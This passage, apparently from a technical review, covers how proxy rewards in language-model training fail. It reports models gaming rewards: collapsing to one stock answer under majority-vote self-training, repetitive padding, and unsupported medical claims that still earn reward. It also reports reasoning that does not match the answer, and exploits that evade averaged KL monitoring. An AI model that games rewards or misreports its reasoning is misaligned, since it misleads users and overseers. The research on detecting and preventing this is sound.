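This explanation doesn't work for problems where the vote is wrong. Suppose that 20% of the responses give the most common wrong answer, 10% give the right one and the rest are scattered. The reward is correct for the scattered 70%, which get 0. But the right answer also gets 0, and only the most common wrong answer is rewarded. With b = 1, the right answer's probability drops from 10% to 7.4%. In the covariance identity, the reward always has a negative covariance with correctness when the vote is wrong, so any improvement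 on such a problem must come from what the model learns on other problems.

Some of that learning probably has little to do with mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest problems in one test set and 22.3% of the hardest. A model that fails easy and hard problems almost equally often probably has some difficulty besides the mathematics, such as not finishing its answer or not writing it in the expected form. Majority voting would help, since a response without a readable answer can't match the majority. After training on each level separately, the model solved 71.2% of the easiest problems and 39.2% of the hardest. Its responses to the easiest problems shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624, with a limit of 3,072.

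He et al. trained a model on 32 problems chosen so that nearly all the majority votes were wrong. After 100 steps, none of the voted answers was correct, yet the model had improved on other competition problems. They suggest that becoming more decisive carries over to problems where the model already leans towards the right answer. Learning to finish and format answers could also explain the improvement. The reward doesn't supply any new mathematics under either explanation.

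### The best case for coherence

The most impressive gain comes from ICM. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports that an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, trained with this method and no human labels, performed about as well as its human-supervised counterpart. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why methods like this can work.

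They consider a complete set of answers, one for each question, and define its coherence as

log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

Coherence is the log of the joint probability that the model gives to all the answers together. In coding theory, something with probability P can be described in about −log₂ P bits. Maximising coherence is therefore equivalent to choosing the set of answers with the shortest description.

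Statisticians have long used such penalties against overfitting. If a set of answers takes L bits to describe and someone checks it on N randomly chosen labelled questions, then with probability at least 1 − δ its accuracy on those questions differs from its overall accuracy by at most

√[ (L · ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2N) ].

With 1,000 labels and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 19 points for a 100-bit set of answers and 59 points for a 1,000-bit one. (Qiu and colleagues print their version with a minus sign before log(1/δ). This must be a slip, because demanding more certainty would then tighten the guarantee.)

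Their main theorem is that a lower bound on accuracy is highest when description length is measured with the probabilities closest to those of the process that generated the true answers. They take a pretrained model to be the best available approximation of that process. The proof relies on strong assumptions. The order of the answers must not affect their joint probability, which is only roughly true of language models. Also, log₂(1/δ) must be much larger than the description length. If a set of answers took 100 bits to describe, δ might have to be 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and the bound would then guarantee nothing with fewer than about 2,000 labels.

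The theorem's main limitation is that its bound guarantees nothing without labels, so it supports using coherence to choose among answers that already fit known cases. Qiu and colleagues hypothesise that a model trained on labelled examples retains the information in them, so that maximising coherence alone would be enough. In their preliminary experiments, coherence was a better proxy for truthfulness than a language model's verdict.

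One of the paper's examples shows how coherence and accuracy can differ. Suppose 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% divide equally among four combinations, with mustard or some other sauce on burgers and ketchup or some other sauce on fries. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers because its joint probability is 30%, compared with 17.5% for mustard and ketchup. But mayonnaise is the right answer to each question only 30% of the time, while mustard and ketchup are each right 35% of the time, so the less coherent pair is more accurate by the paper's definition.

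ICM's mutual predictability favours answers that support each other even more than Qiu and colleagues' measure does. If only one person in 1,000 used mayonnaise on both foods, and nobody used it on just one, each choice would predict the other perfectly. The pair would get the highest possible score for mutual predictability, while Qiu and colleagues' measure would still penalise it by about 10 bits for being rare. An invented story whose parts all imply one another would also get the highest mutual predictability score, even if the story is improbable.

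### Rise and collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by rewarding it for matching the majority vote among its own answers, then tested it on competition problems it had not trained on. At first it improved about as fast as a copy trained on the correct answers, and its accuracy roughly doubled at its peak. On the largest and hardest training set, with about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. When it collapsed, the reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped.

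The collapsed model wrote nearly random tokens, followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This policy maximises the reward, since a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself. It also fails the context-changing test in an extreme way, because the answer hardly depends on the question. But it isn't drift from context in the full sense, since any reader would notice the random tokens. The reward depended only on final answers, so nothing kept the rest of the text coherent.

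For accuracy to collapse towards zero, training has to change the majority answers, not just amplify the model's existing preferences. If each problem converged to its initial majority answer, the model would end up as accurate as a majority vote of the original model, which is usually better than a single answer. The majority answers can change because all the problems share one set of weights, so a habit that earns reward on one problem, such as giving a stock answer, can spread to the others.

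Two other results fit this account. Shafayat and colleagues computed the majority answers once, from the original model, and kept them fixed. Training stayed stable and performed about as well. With fixed answers, a stock answer earns no reward unless it matches the stored one. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on sets of different sizes, and it collapsed with 512 or more problems but not with 32 or 128. Shafayat and colleagues also saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 problems of a single competition. They suggest that the model quickly settles on an answer to each problem, after which all its responses agree and there is nothing left to learn from.

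Different rewards fail in different ways. He and colleagues found that rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses ever shorter, because that probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Ten tokens at 90% each have a joint probability of 35%, and a hundred have one of 0.003%. Averaging over tokens removes this bias but favours repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict. Both entropy-based rewards also led to repetitive padding. Models trained with majority voting or Zhao's certainty reward declined most slowly, but even with the most stable settings found for majority voting, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

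He and colleagues call collapse inevitable, a stronger claim than their data support. In one comparison, almost none of the rewards for the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B were correct by step 200, while more than 80% stayed correct throughout the run for a related model fine-tuned on reasoning. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary RLVR. How long a model can safely learn from its own votes therefore seems to depend on how often its preferred answers are correct at the start.

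### Keeping other answers in play

Developers often add a term to the training objective that encourages varied answers, which researchers call exploration. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, worked out how strong this term has to be in a simplified model of training on one problem. The problem has n possible answers, and an answer's reward is the probability that another sample agrees with it. A second term, of strength c, pulls the policy towards giving all n answers equally often. With ten possible answers, there are three regimes:

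- If c is below 0.1, only policies that favour one answer are stable, and training almost always ends with the answer that was most common at the start.
- If c is above about 0.28, the policy always returns to giving all ten answers equally often.
- In between, the outcome depends on the starting point. An answer that starts at 30%, with the other nine equally common, takes over if c is below about 0.23 and fades if c is above it.

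The larger the leading answer's initial share, up to one half, the stronger the term needed to hold it back, so collapse is easiest to prevent early in training. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, and a bonus for rare answers has to be two to three times as strong if developers add it after this division instead of before.

Exploration that treats all answers alike can keep the right answer from disappearing, but it can't correct a wrong majority because it never changes how the answers rank. On 500 mathematics problems, Hwang and Hwang found that a suitable bonus prevented collapse and made it more likely that at least one of 32 responses was correct. But it lowered the accuracy of single responses, because the model no longer concentrated on its most common answer, which was often right.

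The surviving right answers are useful only if something other than the vote can identify them. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round, and uses an external tool to check candidates so that such an answer can lose. The model can sometimes check candidates itself if checking is much easier than solving. He et al. tested this on puzzles where the model must find an arithmetic expression with a given value. Training on the model's own verdicts worked much better than training on an entropy-based reward. The share of correct verdicts fell at first as the model exploited its own checking, but then recovered.

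### Copying without choosing

A model can also train on its own answers without any reward, by imitating all of them. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) did this with Qwen3-1.7B for five rounds. In each round, the latest version of the model answered the same 3,000 trivia questions, and the researchers fine-tuned it on its answers. They tested each version on 600 separate multiple-choice questions.

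Accuracy barely changed, falling from 57.3% to 56.7%, and confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before (0.704, compared with 0.711). The main change was that the model's probabilities became sharper. The researchers had rescaled the original model's confidence to match its accuracy, and on that scale the final model was overconfident by 4.9 points. The damage was worst among the fifth of the questions on which the model was most confident, where users are most likely to trust it. Accuracy on those questions fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

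Imitating one's own samples doesn't have to cause this. If the answers are exact samples from the policy, the expected gradient of their log-probability is

Σ π(y) · ∇ log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The covariance identity gives the same result, because copying every sample amounts to giving them all the same reward, and the covariance of anything with a constant is zero. Individual updates are still noisy, but they don't push the model in any consistent direction.

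The experiment broke this condition in two ways. First, the model trained on each answer twice. By the second pass, it had already changed since producing the answer, and the repetition pulled it towards that particular text. Second, the sampler left out unlikely tokens, as is common practice. Whenever one token had a probability of at least 95%, the sampler always chose it, so it appeared in the training data as if it were certain. This happened at 73% of the steps in the first round and at 90% by the end, because the sampler keeps fewer tokens as the model's probabilities become more concentrated.

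Over four rounds, the entropy of the model's distribution on its own answers fell by 60%. It fell by about 46% with exact sampling and by about 21% with a single pass over each answer. With both changes it stayed flat, as the argument predicts, although Sumit and colleagues ran that version only once. Less training doesn't fully explain the benefit of the single pass, because entropy fell by about 40% in a model that trained for the same number of steps but saw half of the answers twice.

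However, flat entropy didn't guarantee good calibration. The model trained with both changes was underconfident by 7.3 points on the multiple-choice questions. These results come from one small model, so the size of the effects may not carry over to larger ones.

Choosing which answers the model copies reintroduces a reward. In another single run, the researchers trained the model only on the half of its answers in which it was most confident. It ended up overconfident by 4.6 points, while the confidence of models trained on a random half stayed within about half a point of their accuracy on average.

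## Rewarding only the final answer

Majority votes and most forms of RLVR score only a response's final answer. This leaves some models overconfident, and it also gives a model the same reward whether it finds the answer in the documents it is given or remembers it from training.

### Two routes to the same answer

*MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) gives an example from a medical agent, a model that searches clinical guidelines, a medical database and research abstracts before it answers. Two versions of the agent were asked which drug treatment to start for a 62-year-old man with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes who had a heart attack two years earlier. Both correctly answered metformin with empagliflozin.

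The first version was trained with a reward for right answers only. It ran one search, then found and cited a guideline recommending metformin plus a drug proven to benefit the heart. It added from memory, without a citation, that drugs in empagliflozin's class had reduced major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. The actual reduction in those events was 14%, and 38% was the reduction in cardiovascular deaths. The second version was trained with a reward that also covered its use of evidence. It ran three searches, found the trial report and correctly linked the 38% to deaths. A reward for right answers gives both versions the same score, even though a doctor relying on the first would overestimate the reduction in major cardiovascular events nearly threefold.

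Older systems for captioning images and summarising articles had a related problem. Researchers sometimes trained them to score well on overlap metrics such as CIDEr and ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases an output shares with human-written references. A caption for a kitchen photograph could score higher by mentioning a sink, even if the photograph didn't show one, because kitchen captions often mention sinks. These metrics at least covered the whole text, whereas an outcome-only reward ignores everything before the answer.

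Ignoring the source isn't the same as discouraging its use, however. Let f be the share of a model's attempts that use the source, a its accuracy on those attempts, and m its accuracy when it answers from memory. By the covariance identity, a reward for right answers changes f at the rate

f · (1 − f) · (a − m).

Training therefore makes the model use the source more when reading is more accurate than remembering, and less when it is less accurate. Suppose a model reads the document in 60 of 100 attempts and gets 48 of them right, then answers from memory in the other 40 and gets 36 right. Memory is more accurate (90% against 80%), so training shifts the model towards it, but only slightly. Even unlimited optimisation pressure only removes the wrong answers, which reduces use of the document from 60% to 57%.

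A large decline needs another cause. Training may teach the model more facts, which makes its memory more reliable. The model may also read less if it has limited searches or tokens. And a habit that works on familiar questions can spread to questions where the document matters, much as stock answers spread under majority voting. If this account is right, the risk should be highest in subjects that models know well, such as the medicine covered in exams, and lowest with private documents they have never seen.

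### A medical agent with and without a faithfulness reward

*MedAgent-R1* is probably the closest test of the general claim about drift, because it measures coherence and support separately before and after training. Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on 38,000 worked examples filtered for right answers and supported claims. They then applied reinforcement learning to copies of the fine-tuned model, using 12,000 other medical questions. Each copy had to search, summarise the evidence with a citation for every claim, and then answer.

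| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Outcome-only reward | With faithfulness reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.6% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| Uncited or unsupported claims | 16.5% | 31.8% | 4.7% |
| Overlap with doctors' evidence (0–100) | 65.1 | 58.7 | 82.6 |
| Medical correctness (0–5) | 3.78 | 4.38 | 4.35 |
| Internal consistency (0–5) | 3.42 | 4.20 | 4.42 |
| Factual support (0–5) | 3.25 | 2.82 | 4.55 |
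| Avoidance of overclaiming (0–5) | 3.10 | 3.00 | 4.40 |

GPT-5.5 gave the marks from 0 to 5. For factual support, a 3 means the cited evidence supports most major claims, and a 2 means many important claims lack support. For the overlap score, three doctors listed the claims that a good evidence summary should contain for 800 questions. The score combines the share of the model's claims that match the list with the share of the list that the model covers.

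Outcome-only training raised correctness by 0.60 and consistency by 0.78, while factual support fell by 0.43. Coherence improved while support from the sources got worse, as the drift claim predicts. This is easy to miss because the average of the five marks (the fifth is relevance, which rose by 0.30) went up from 3.42 to 3.65.

Support fell under a reward that didn't check it. The reward didn't score consistency or polish either, so the cause differs slightly from the one in the popular version of the claim. A developer therefore can't prevent drift just by removing the bias towards assured wording.

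The 31.8% that Chen and colleagues call a fabrication rate includes every claim without a citation, even if the claim is true. In the diabetes case, the first agent also stated from memory how poor a patient's kidney function can be before the drug is unsuitable, and the limit it gave roughly matched the drug's label. The increase itself seems reliable. When two doctors checked 300 claims, they agreed with GPT-5.5 on 91% of them and found a similar gap between the two trained models. Uncited or unsupported claims rose similarly in a larger model with 14 billion parameters, from 15.2% to 30.5% under the outcome-only reward.

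#### Taking the evidence away

The researchers also replaced the search results with results for unrelated questions, or removed them.

| Accuracy | Before reinforcement learning | Outcome-only reward | With faithfulness reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal evidence | 69.6% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| Irrelevant evidence | 61.3% | 69.4% | 58.5% |
| No evidence | 57.9% | 67.8% | 54.6% |

(The drops are approximate. The researchers report running this test on the 800 questions, but the figures for normal evidence are identical to those for the much larger full benchmarks.)

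Outcome-only training raised accuracy by about 10 points without evidence and about 5 points with it, so the benefit of having evidence shrank from about 12 points to 7. This fits the explanation that training made the model's memory more reliable. The model still did better with evidence, so it was still using its sources at least to some extent.

Chen and colleagues reasonably treat the small drop as a sign that the outcome-only model bypasses its evidence. But a small drop isn't bad in itself, because irrelevant documents don't change the right answer, and many users would prefer a model that still gets it right. The model with the faithfulness reward did worse without evidence than it had before reinforcement learning. Testing with documents that support a different answer would show whether a model ignores its sources or only disregards irrelevant text.

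#### How the faithfulness reward works

To compute the reward, a separate, smaller model estimates the probability that a cited search result supports a claim. If this probability is above 0.7 for every claim in the summary, a right answer earns 1 point, and the response also earns half the average probability. If any claim fails, a right answer earns nothing and the response loses 0.25 points. Smaller reward terms encourage relevant searches and discourage unnecessary ones.

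Leaving those smaller terms aside, a right answer with an average support of 0.9 scores 1.45 points. A wrong answer with good support scores 0.45, which is more than the −0.25 for a right answer with one unsupported claim. Even so, accuracy was slightly higher than under the outcome-only reward.

Making the reward for a correct answer depend on support was important. When the researchers kept the bonus for support but rewarded correct answers whether or not they were supported, 12.8% of claims were uncited or unsupported. With neither the bonus nor this condition, the figure was 28.5%.

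The faithfulness reward also led to safer advice in 1,000 open-ended consultations, according to GPT-5.5's scores. Outcome-only training had raised the safety score only from 50.5 to 51.3 out of 100, while the faithfulness reward raised it to 64.5. Chen and colleagues note that their reward can require written claims to be supported by the evidence but can't ensure that the evidence influenced the decision. The large drop in accuracy without evidence suggests that the evidence did influence the decision in this case.

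### When the documents come with the question

The medical agent chose its own searches, but in many other tasks the model receives the documents with the question, so it cannot avoid evidence through its choice of searches. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) studied such tasks by checking each step of a model's reasoning. A step is faithful if the supplied text states or logically implies its claims.

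In the human-labelled part of their benchmark, 49.5% of the responses with at least one unfaithful step still reached the right answer. A reward for the final answer alone would have reinforced those steps. The researchers had picked these responses because AI judges disagreed about them, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary use.

They then trained three sizes of Qwen3 with reinforcement learning. The task reward measured only how well the final answer matched the reference. A second version of the training added a process reward from a model trained to recognise unfaithful steps. Each cell in the table gives the score before training, after training with the task reward alone, and after training with both rewards.

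| Model | Logic questions | Questions across several documents | Faithfulness (Qwen judge) | Faithfulness (Gemma judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 50.7 / 53.5 / 56.0 | 17.7 / 39.1 / 40.1 | 67.7 / 63.6 / 74.6 | 68.2 / 64.8 / 74.1 |
| 4B | 69.5 / 70.2 / 72.3 | 49.1 / 53.8 / 55.2 | 77.3 / 77.7 / 78.7 | 74.3 / 75.6 / 76.2 |
| 8B | 69.7 / 73.5 / 73.9 | 53.2 / 60.2 / 63.5 | 78.3 / 76.1 / 79.1 | 78.4 / 77.5 / 79.8 |

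The smallest model's results fit the drift claim well. Its score on the document questions more than doubled under the task reward, while both judges found its steps less faithful. The 4B model became slightly more faithful and the 8B model slightly less, but changes of one or two points could easily be noise. The results show clear harm to faithfulness from the task reward only in the smallest model, and no steady trend with size.

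Adding the process reward gave the best result in every column. Some of the gain in faithfulness may come from fitting these particular judges. Qwen3.5-27B, one of the judges, was also among the three models whose agreed labels trained the process reward, and another of the three was a Gemma 4 model. But the task scores, which did not depend on the judges, also improved. Checking the steps seems to have helped the models find the right answers, which is good evidence that accuracy and faithfulness do not have to trade off against each other.

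#### Putting the context into the answer key

A developer can also make an outcome-only reward depend on the documents by changing the questions. In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) used questions that require facts from several documents. Some questions lacked a document with a necessary fact, and the correct answer to these was "I don't know". These questions build the context-changing test into the training data, because a model that recalls the original answer from memory gets them wrong.

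Under these conditions, ordinary outcome-only training reduced invented answers. Averaged over three test sets, Llama 3.1 8B's right answers rose from 62.3% to 80.7%, and its wrong answers fell from 30.4% to 16.1%. The rest were unnecessary refusals. For Qwen 2.5 7B, right answers rose from 67.8% to 82.8%, but wrong answers fell only from 16.2% to 14.4%.

The written reasoning didn't improve in the same way. At the start of training, the required documents supported 51.4% of Qwen's reasoning steps, and outcome-only training brought no meaningful increase. So the reward taught the model to give better answers, and to decline more appropriately, without making its reasoning more faithful. (The measure is strict. It also counts a true but irrelevant step as unfaithful.)

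Gui and colleagues raised the share of supported steps to 82.5% by changing two things. The first was the reward for the answer. If x is the model's initial rate of right answers and y its initial rate of wrong ones, a right answer scores y, a wrong one scores −x, and an unnecessary "I don't know" scores zero. Guessing therefore has a positive expected reward only when the chance of being right exceeds x/(x + y). Qwen began at 59.2% right and 16.3% wrong on the test set closest to its training data, which would give a threshold of about 78%.

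The second change, a step filter, limits which steps the reward affects. If a response does better than the group's average, training reinforces only its supported steps. If it does worse, training penalises only its unsupported steps, so the model doesn't unlearn sound reasoning because of a later mistake. With both changes, Qwen got 82.4% right and 7.3% wrong. The new answer reward alone gave 79.8% and 8.8%, and the step filter alone gave 77.8% and 12.0%. Most of the reduction in wrong answers came from the answer reward, while the step filter helped recover the accuracy lost with the answer reward.

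### Reasoning that does not match the answer

An outcome-only reward also doesn't measure whether the written reasoning has anything to do with the answer. That connection is separate from faithfulness to a source, because a model can reason consistently from a misread document, or quote the document accurately and then choose an answer for some other reason.

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, tested whether models' reasoning is faithful by planting a flawed argument at the start of it and letting the model continue. To count as faithful, a model's reasoning, explanation and answer must agree, unless the text explains a change of position. The planted argument must also change the position of either the reasoning or the answer. They used only cases in which the planted argument opposed the model's original position.

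Two model families have public versions from different training stages. MiMo-7B was faithful in 59.3% of cases as a base model, 60.1% after fine-tuning on examples, and 46.3% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 65.9%, 61.4% and 50.9%. In both families, adding reinforcement learning to the fine-tuned model lowered faithfulness by more than 10 percentage points.

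Han and colleagues suggest that current rewards cover format and correctness but not consistency. That can't be the whole explanation, because the score stayed at 58.7% when MiMo's developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, even though such training doesn't reward consistency either. Something about combining reinforcement learning with fine-tuning seems to matter.

The paper's definition also counts a model as unfaithful if it points out the planted mistake and returns to its original answer, because the planted argument didn't change its final answer. Training that made a model better at catching mistakes could therefore lower its score. This flaw probably doesn't explain most of the failures, since the most common problem across the 12 main models was inconsistency after the planted argument, where the model typically changed its position without explaining why.

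#### Vision-language models

In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) tracked the change as they trained Qwen 2.5 VL 7B on counting and spatial questions about images. A response earned 0.1 for the right format and 1 if its answer was also correct. A second model judged whether the conclusion of the reasoning matched the final answer.

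As training continued, accuracy rose, but the share of responses with correct and matching reasoning generally fell. Results varied a lot between random seeds, sometimes more than between training datasets, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The researchers also added captions and opening lines of reasoning, some correct and some misleading, to the training questions. This taught the model to resist misleading captions, but it resisted misleading reasoning less well, and its answers still became less consistent with its own reasoning. Rewarding the model for answers that matched its reasoning restored the consistency, but when the researchers combined this reward with the added text, the model exploited that reward too.

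Zhao and colleagues found much better agreement in closed models such as o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, even with misleading text. The developers of these models don't publish enough about their training to explain the difference, but the result shows that strong reasoning models don't have to behave this way.

The RFEval results and these don't fit the idea that optimisation makes text steadily more coherent as it becomes detached from its context. Internal consistency rose in the medical agent, but here the reasoning and the answer stopped agreeing, which a reader can see without consulting any source. Rewarding only the outcome leaves the reasoning free to change, and the direction of change seems to depend on the model and the task.

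#### The same kind of reward in chess

Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, provide the clearest evidence that the starting model matters. They taught Qwen 2.5 7B chess by fine-tuning it on examples and then using reinforcement learning. One set of examples showed a position and the best move. Another showed the best sequence of four to six moves by the two sides, followed by the expected change in the position's value.

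Reinforcement learning led to fewer hallucinations and much better moves. When it followed training on single moves, however, the model's reasoning was inconsistent with the move it chose. Training on sequences of moves first made reinforcement learning more stable and produced reasoning that matched the move, with comparable final playing strength.

A plausible explanation is that the first model had already learned to choose a move without reasoning about it. It could earn the reward that way, so the reward did little to shape the text it wrote before the move. The second model had learned to work through a line of play, which is closer to the reasoning it later had to write. Dionisopoulos and colleagues think the sequences taught it how positions develop and how to evaluate them.

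These results count against any claim that outcome-only rewards generally make reasoning less truthful. A chess engine can evaluate a huge number of positions, and a model can't remember the best move in most of them. Representing the board accurately therefore helps the model earn the reward, much as reading the context helps when its memory is unreliable.

### When a document and memory disagree

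Fine-tuning on example conversations can have the same weakness as an outcome-only reward. If a document in the training data repeats what the model already knows, the model can predict the right response from either source. In 2024, researchers reported that instruction tuning could make models worse at picking out information from a user's text. Others described a "context-parametric inversion", in which reliance on the context first grew during tuning and then declined, while scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. ("Parametric" knowledge is what the model stores in its weights.)

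A decline in reliance on context isn't necessarily a fault, as a more recent comparison shows. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) gave small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models false statements about familiar facts, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball". The base models' answers followed the false statement 65% to 87% of the time, compared with 22% to 37% for their instruction-tuned versions.

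Rejecting a false claim made without support is good judgement, unless the instructions restrict the model to the supplied text. Most people who read a false sentence about Messi's sport and then had to name the sport would still say football. By the context-changing test, however, the tuned models have drifted, because their answers often stayed the same when the context changed.

The tuned models accepted the false claim that Messi played basketball much more often when the passage was longer. When the text added that he was a professional drafted into the NBA and celebrated for his play on the court, they accepted the claim in 88% to 99% of cases, nearly as often as the base models. The added details were as false as the original claim and came from the same source. The models apparently treated a coherent story as stronger evidence, a mistake that human raters and AI judges also make.

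The researchers then examined the models' attention heads, which carry information from one part of the text to another. Mostly the same heads were important before and after tuning. In the base models, suppressing the five heads most responsible for using the context made the models follow it 31 to 83 percentage points less often, while suppressing random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning changes how strongly existing components act and doesn't build new ones. If so, training can change how much a model relies on the document or its memory without destroying its ability to use either.

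#### Three situations

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that studies of such conflicts disagree because they mix three situations:

- The model sees only a document that contradicts what it learned. Here the quality of the document should matter most.
- The model has already given its own answer when the document arrives. Here it matters how well the model knows the fact.
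- The instructions determine which source the model should use.

The paper tested this on five models with 450 facts, mostly about films, books and other creative works. When only a false statement came before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the statement 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When these two models had first given their own answer, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%.

In the second situation, all five models were more likely to resist a false statement about a well-known subject. When a subject had ten times as many Wikipedia page views, Claude's odds of accepting the false statement were about 60% lower. Llama 4 Maverick accepted 84.6% of false statements about the most obscure third of subjects and 53.8% of those about the most popular third.

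The framework fits the difference between the bare statement about Messi and the longer passage, since both belong to the first situation and differ in the quality of the text. But it doesn't explain why the tuned models in the Messi study usually rejected a one-sentence falsehood, while Claude and GPT-5.5 nearly always accepted one. Jeripity Venkata's false statements may have been easier to believe, because they replaced, for instance, one film director with another rather than a footballer's sport with basketball. The two studies also used different models, so their results can't show which difference matters.

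Instructions had the largest effect for some models. Models followed the document almost every time when instructed to rely only on it, but still followed it between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model, when instructed to use their own knowledge. A model at the upper end of that range relies on its context far too much. A drop in context-following after training is therefore evidence of harmful drift only on questions where the document should take priority. On other questions, it may be an improvement.

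## Limiting the pressure and repairing the proxy

Scoring rules for stated confidence and rewards for supported claims each correct a particular fault in a proxy. Developers can also use more general remedies, which either limit how hard they optimise the proxy or make it more accurate.

### What each limit controls

The KL penalty has weight λ = 1/b, so a large λ means low pressure. In the exact solution, scoring an answer 2 points too high multiplies its odds against a correctly scored answer by e^(2/λ), which is about 7 when λ is 1 and 55 when λ is 0.5. Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that the loss from training on a proxy grows exponentially with the size of its errors and with 1/λ. These odds do grow that way, but the loss can't exceed the range of the target. In the earlier example with supported, hedged and detached answers, training on the true values instead of the proxy would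 raise the expected target by 0.08 at b = 1, 0.30 at b = 2 and 0.58 at b = 3, and could never raise it by more than 1.

They also derive how much proxy score a given penalty lets through. For the exact solution π, log [π(y)/π₀(y)] equals u(y)/λ − log Z. The average of this under π is D(π ‖ π₀), and its average under π₀ is −D(π₀ ‖ π). Subtracting the two gives

rise in expected proxy = λ · [ D(π ‖ π₀) + D(π₀ ‖ π) ].

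The target doesn't appear in this formula. In the three-answer example with λ = 1, the two divergences are 0.184 and 0.179, so the proxy rises by 0.363, while the expected target rises by only 0.002.

Early stopping limits the number of training steps. This controls pressure less directly than a KL penalty, because one step can change the model a lot or hardly at all. In Gao's experiments, early stopping reached the same gold score as a KL penalty.

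Best-of-n also prevents any single output's probability from rising more than n-fold. A KL penalty restricts only an average across outputs, so one output can go from one in a million to one in a thousand while adding just 0.006 to the divergence.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared best-of-n with three common training methods on summarisation and on safe responses to harmful prompts. At every KL divergence they tested, best-of-n came close to the largest possible gain in the reward model's score, while the training methods fell well short. Best-of-n therefore raises the proxy score efficiently for a given divergence, but this helps only as far as the proxy is right. It also takes a lot of computation, since getting near the limit at the highest divergences required almost 10,000 drafts per prompt.

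### When the exploit is already common

All these limits protect best against behaviour that is rare in the starting model. Suppose an exploit always gets the highest proxy score. The table shows the smallest KL divergence at which the exploit can make up 80% of the outputs, and its share if a developer keeps the best of 10 draws.

| Starting share of the exploit | KL divergence needed to reach 80% | Share after best-of-10 |
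|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | 89% |
| 1% | 3.2 | 10% |
| 0.01% | 6.9 | 0.1% |

A limit that stops bizarre exploits may therefore do little to stop ordinary ones, such as inventing an answer to an unanswerable question. This exploit is ordinary because pretraining text usually supplies the missing detail.

Averaging over prompts weakens the protection further. Suppose 5% of prompts are unanswerable, and the model goes from inventing answers to them 20% of the time to always inventing one, while nothing else changes. The divergence on those prompts is log 5, or about 1.6, but the average over all prompts is only 0.08. A developer who monitors the average could easily miss this. Measuring the divergence separately for unanswerable prompts would help, but the answers could still be dishonest even if that divergence were small.

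### Choosing when to stop

A team needs a measure other than the proxy to find the point where further optimisation starts to do harm. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, used a stronger model as a stand-in for a human expert. In one of their two settings, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, another copy of Qwen3-8B graded them during training, and Claude Opus 4.1 was the stand-in. Every 50 to 100 steps, the stronger model graded some of the latest outputs. Once its scores began to fall, the researchers went back to the previous saved version of the model they were training.

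The expert's score typically peaked within a few hundred steps, but the peak came at different points in different runs, even with identical data. A team therefore can't find the right number of steps once and reuse it. Ye and Benton also found overoptimisation hard to reverse, which is a good reason to save versions of the model often.

The checks have to be large enough to detect a real decline. When Opus 4.1 graded the same story several times, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100. With 100 stories, that noise alone gives the average a standard error of 0.4 to 0.5 points, and differences between stories add more. In their later experiments, Ye and Benton used checks of about this size and ignored declines smaller than one standard deviation.

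Early stopping does not improve a poor proxy. The researchers defined the possible improvement as the gain from training directly on the expert's scores, which was 39 points for the stories. With the weak grader and early stopping, Qwen3-8B achieved 8% of that gain. In the other setting, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for alignment research experiments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert, and early stopping achieved 39% of a possible 18 points. Improving on these results required a better grader.

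### Averaging several reward models

An ensemble replaces one reward model's score with the average score of several models, perhaps from separate training runs. If their errors are independent, an output that one model scores too high will often get a more accurate score from the others.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues justify this theoretically. If the reward models are random draws from some distribution, a policy optimised against the average of n of them approaches the policy optimised against the distribution's mean, and the gap shrinks as 1/√n. If that mean equals the true reward, the loss falls to zero as n grows.

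If the reward models share an error, adding more models doesn't remove it. Suppose that each model scores invented citations 1.5 points too high on average, with an independent error that has a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the scores of 16 models cuts the standard deviation of the independent error to 0.25 but leaves the 1.5-point error unchanged. At λ = 0.5, this shared error multiplies the odds of an answer with an invented citation by about 20. Shared errors are likely because developers often build all the models in an ensemble from the same base model. Researchers call this problem "herding".

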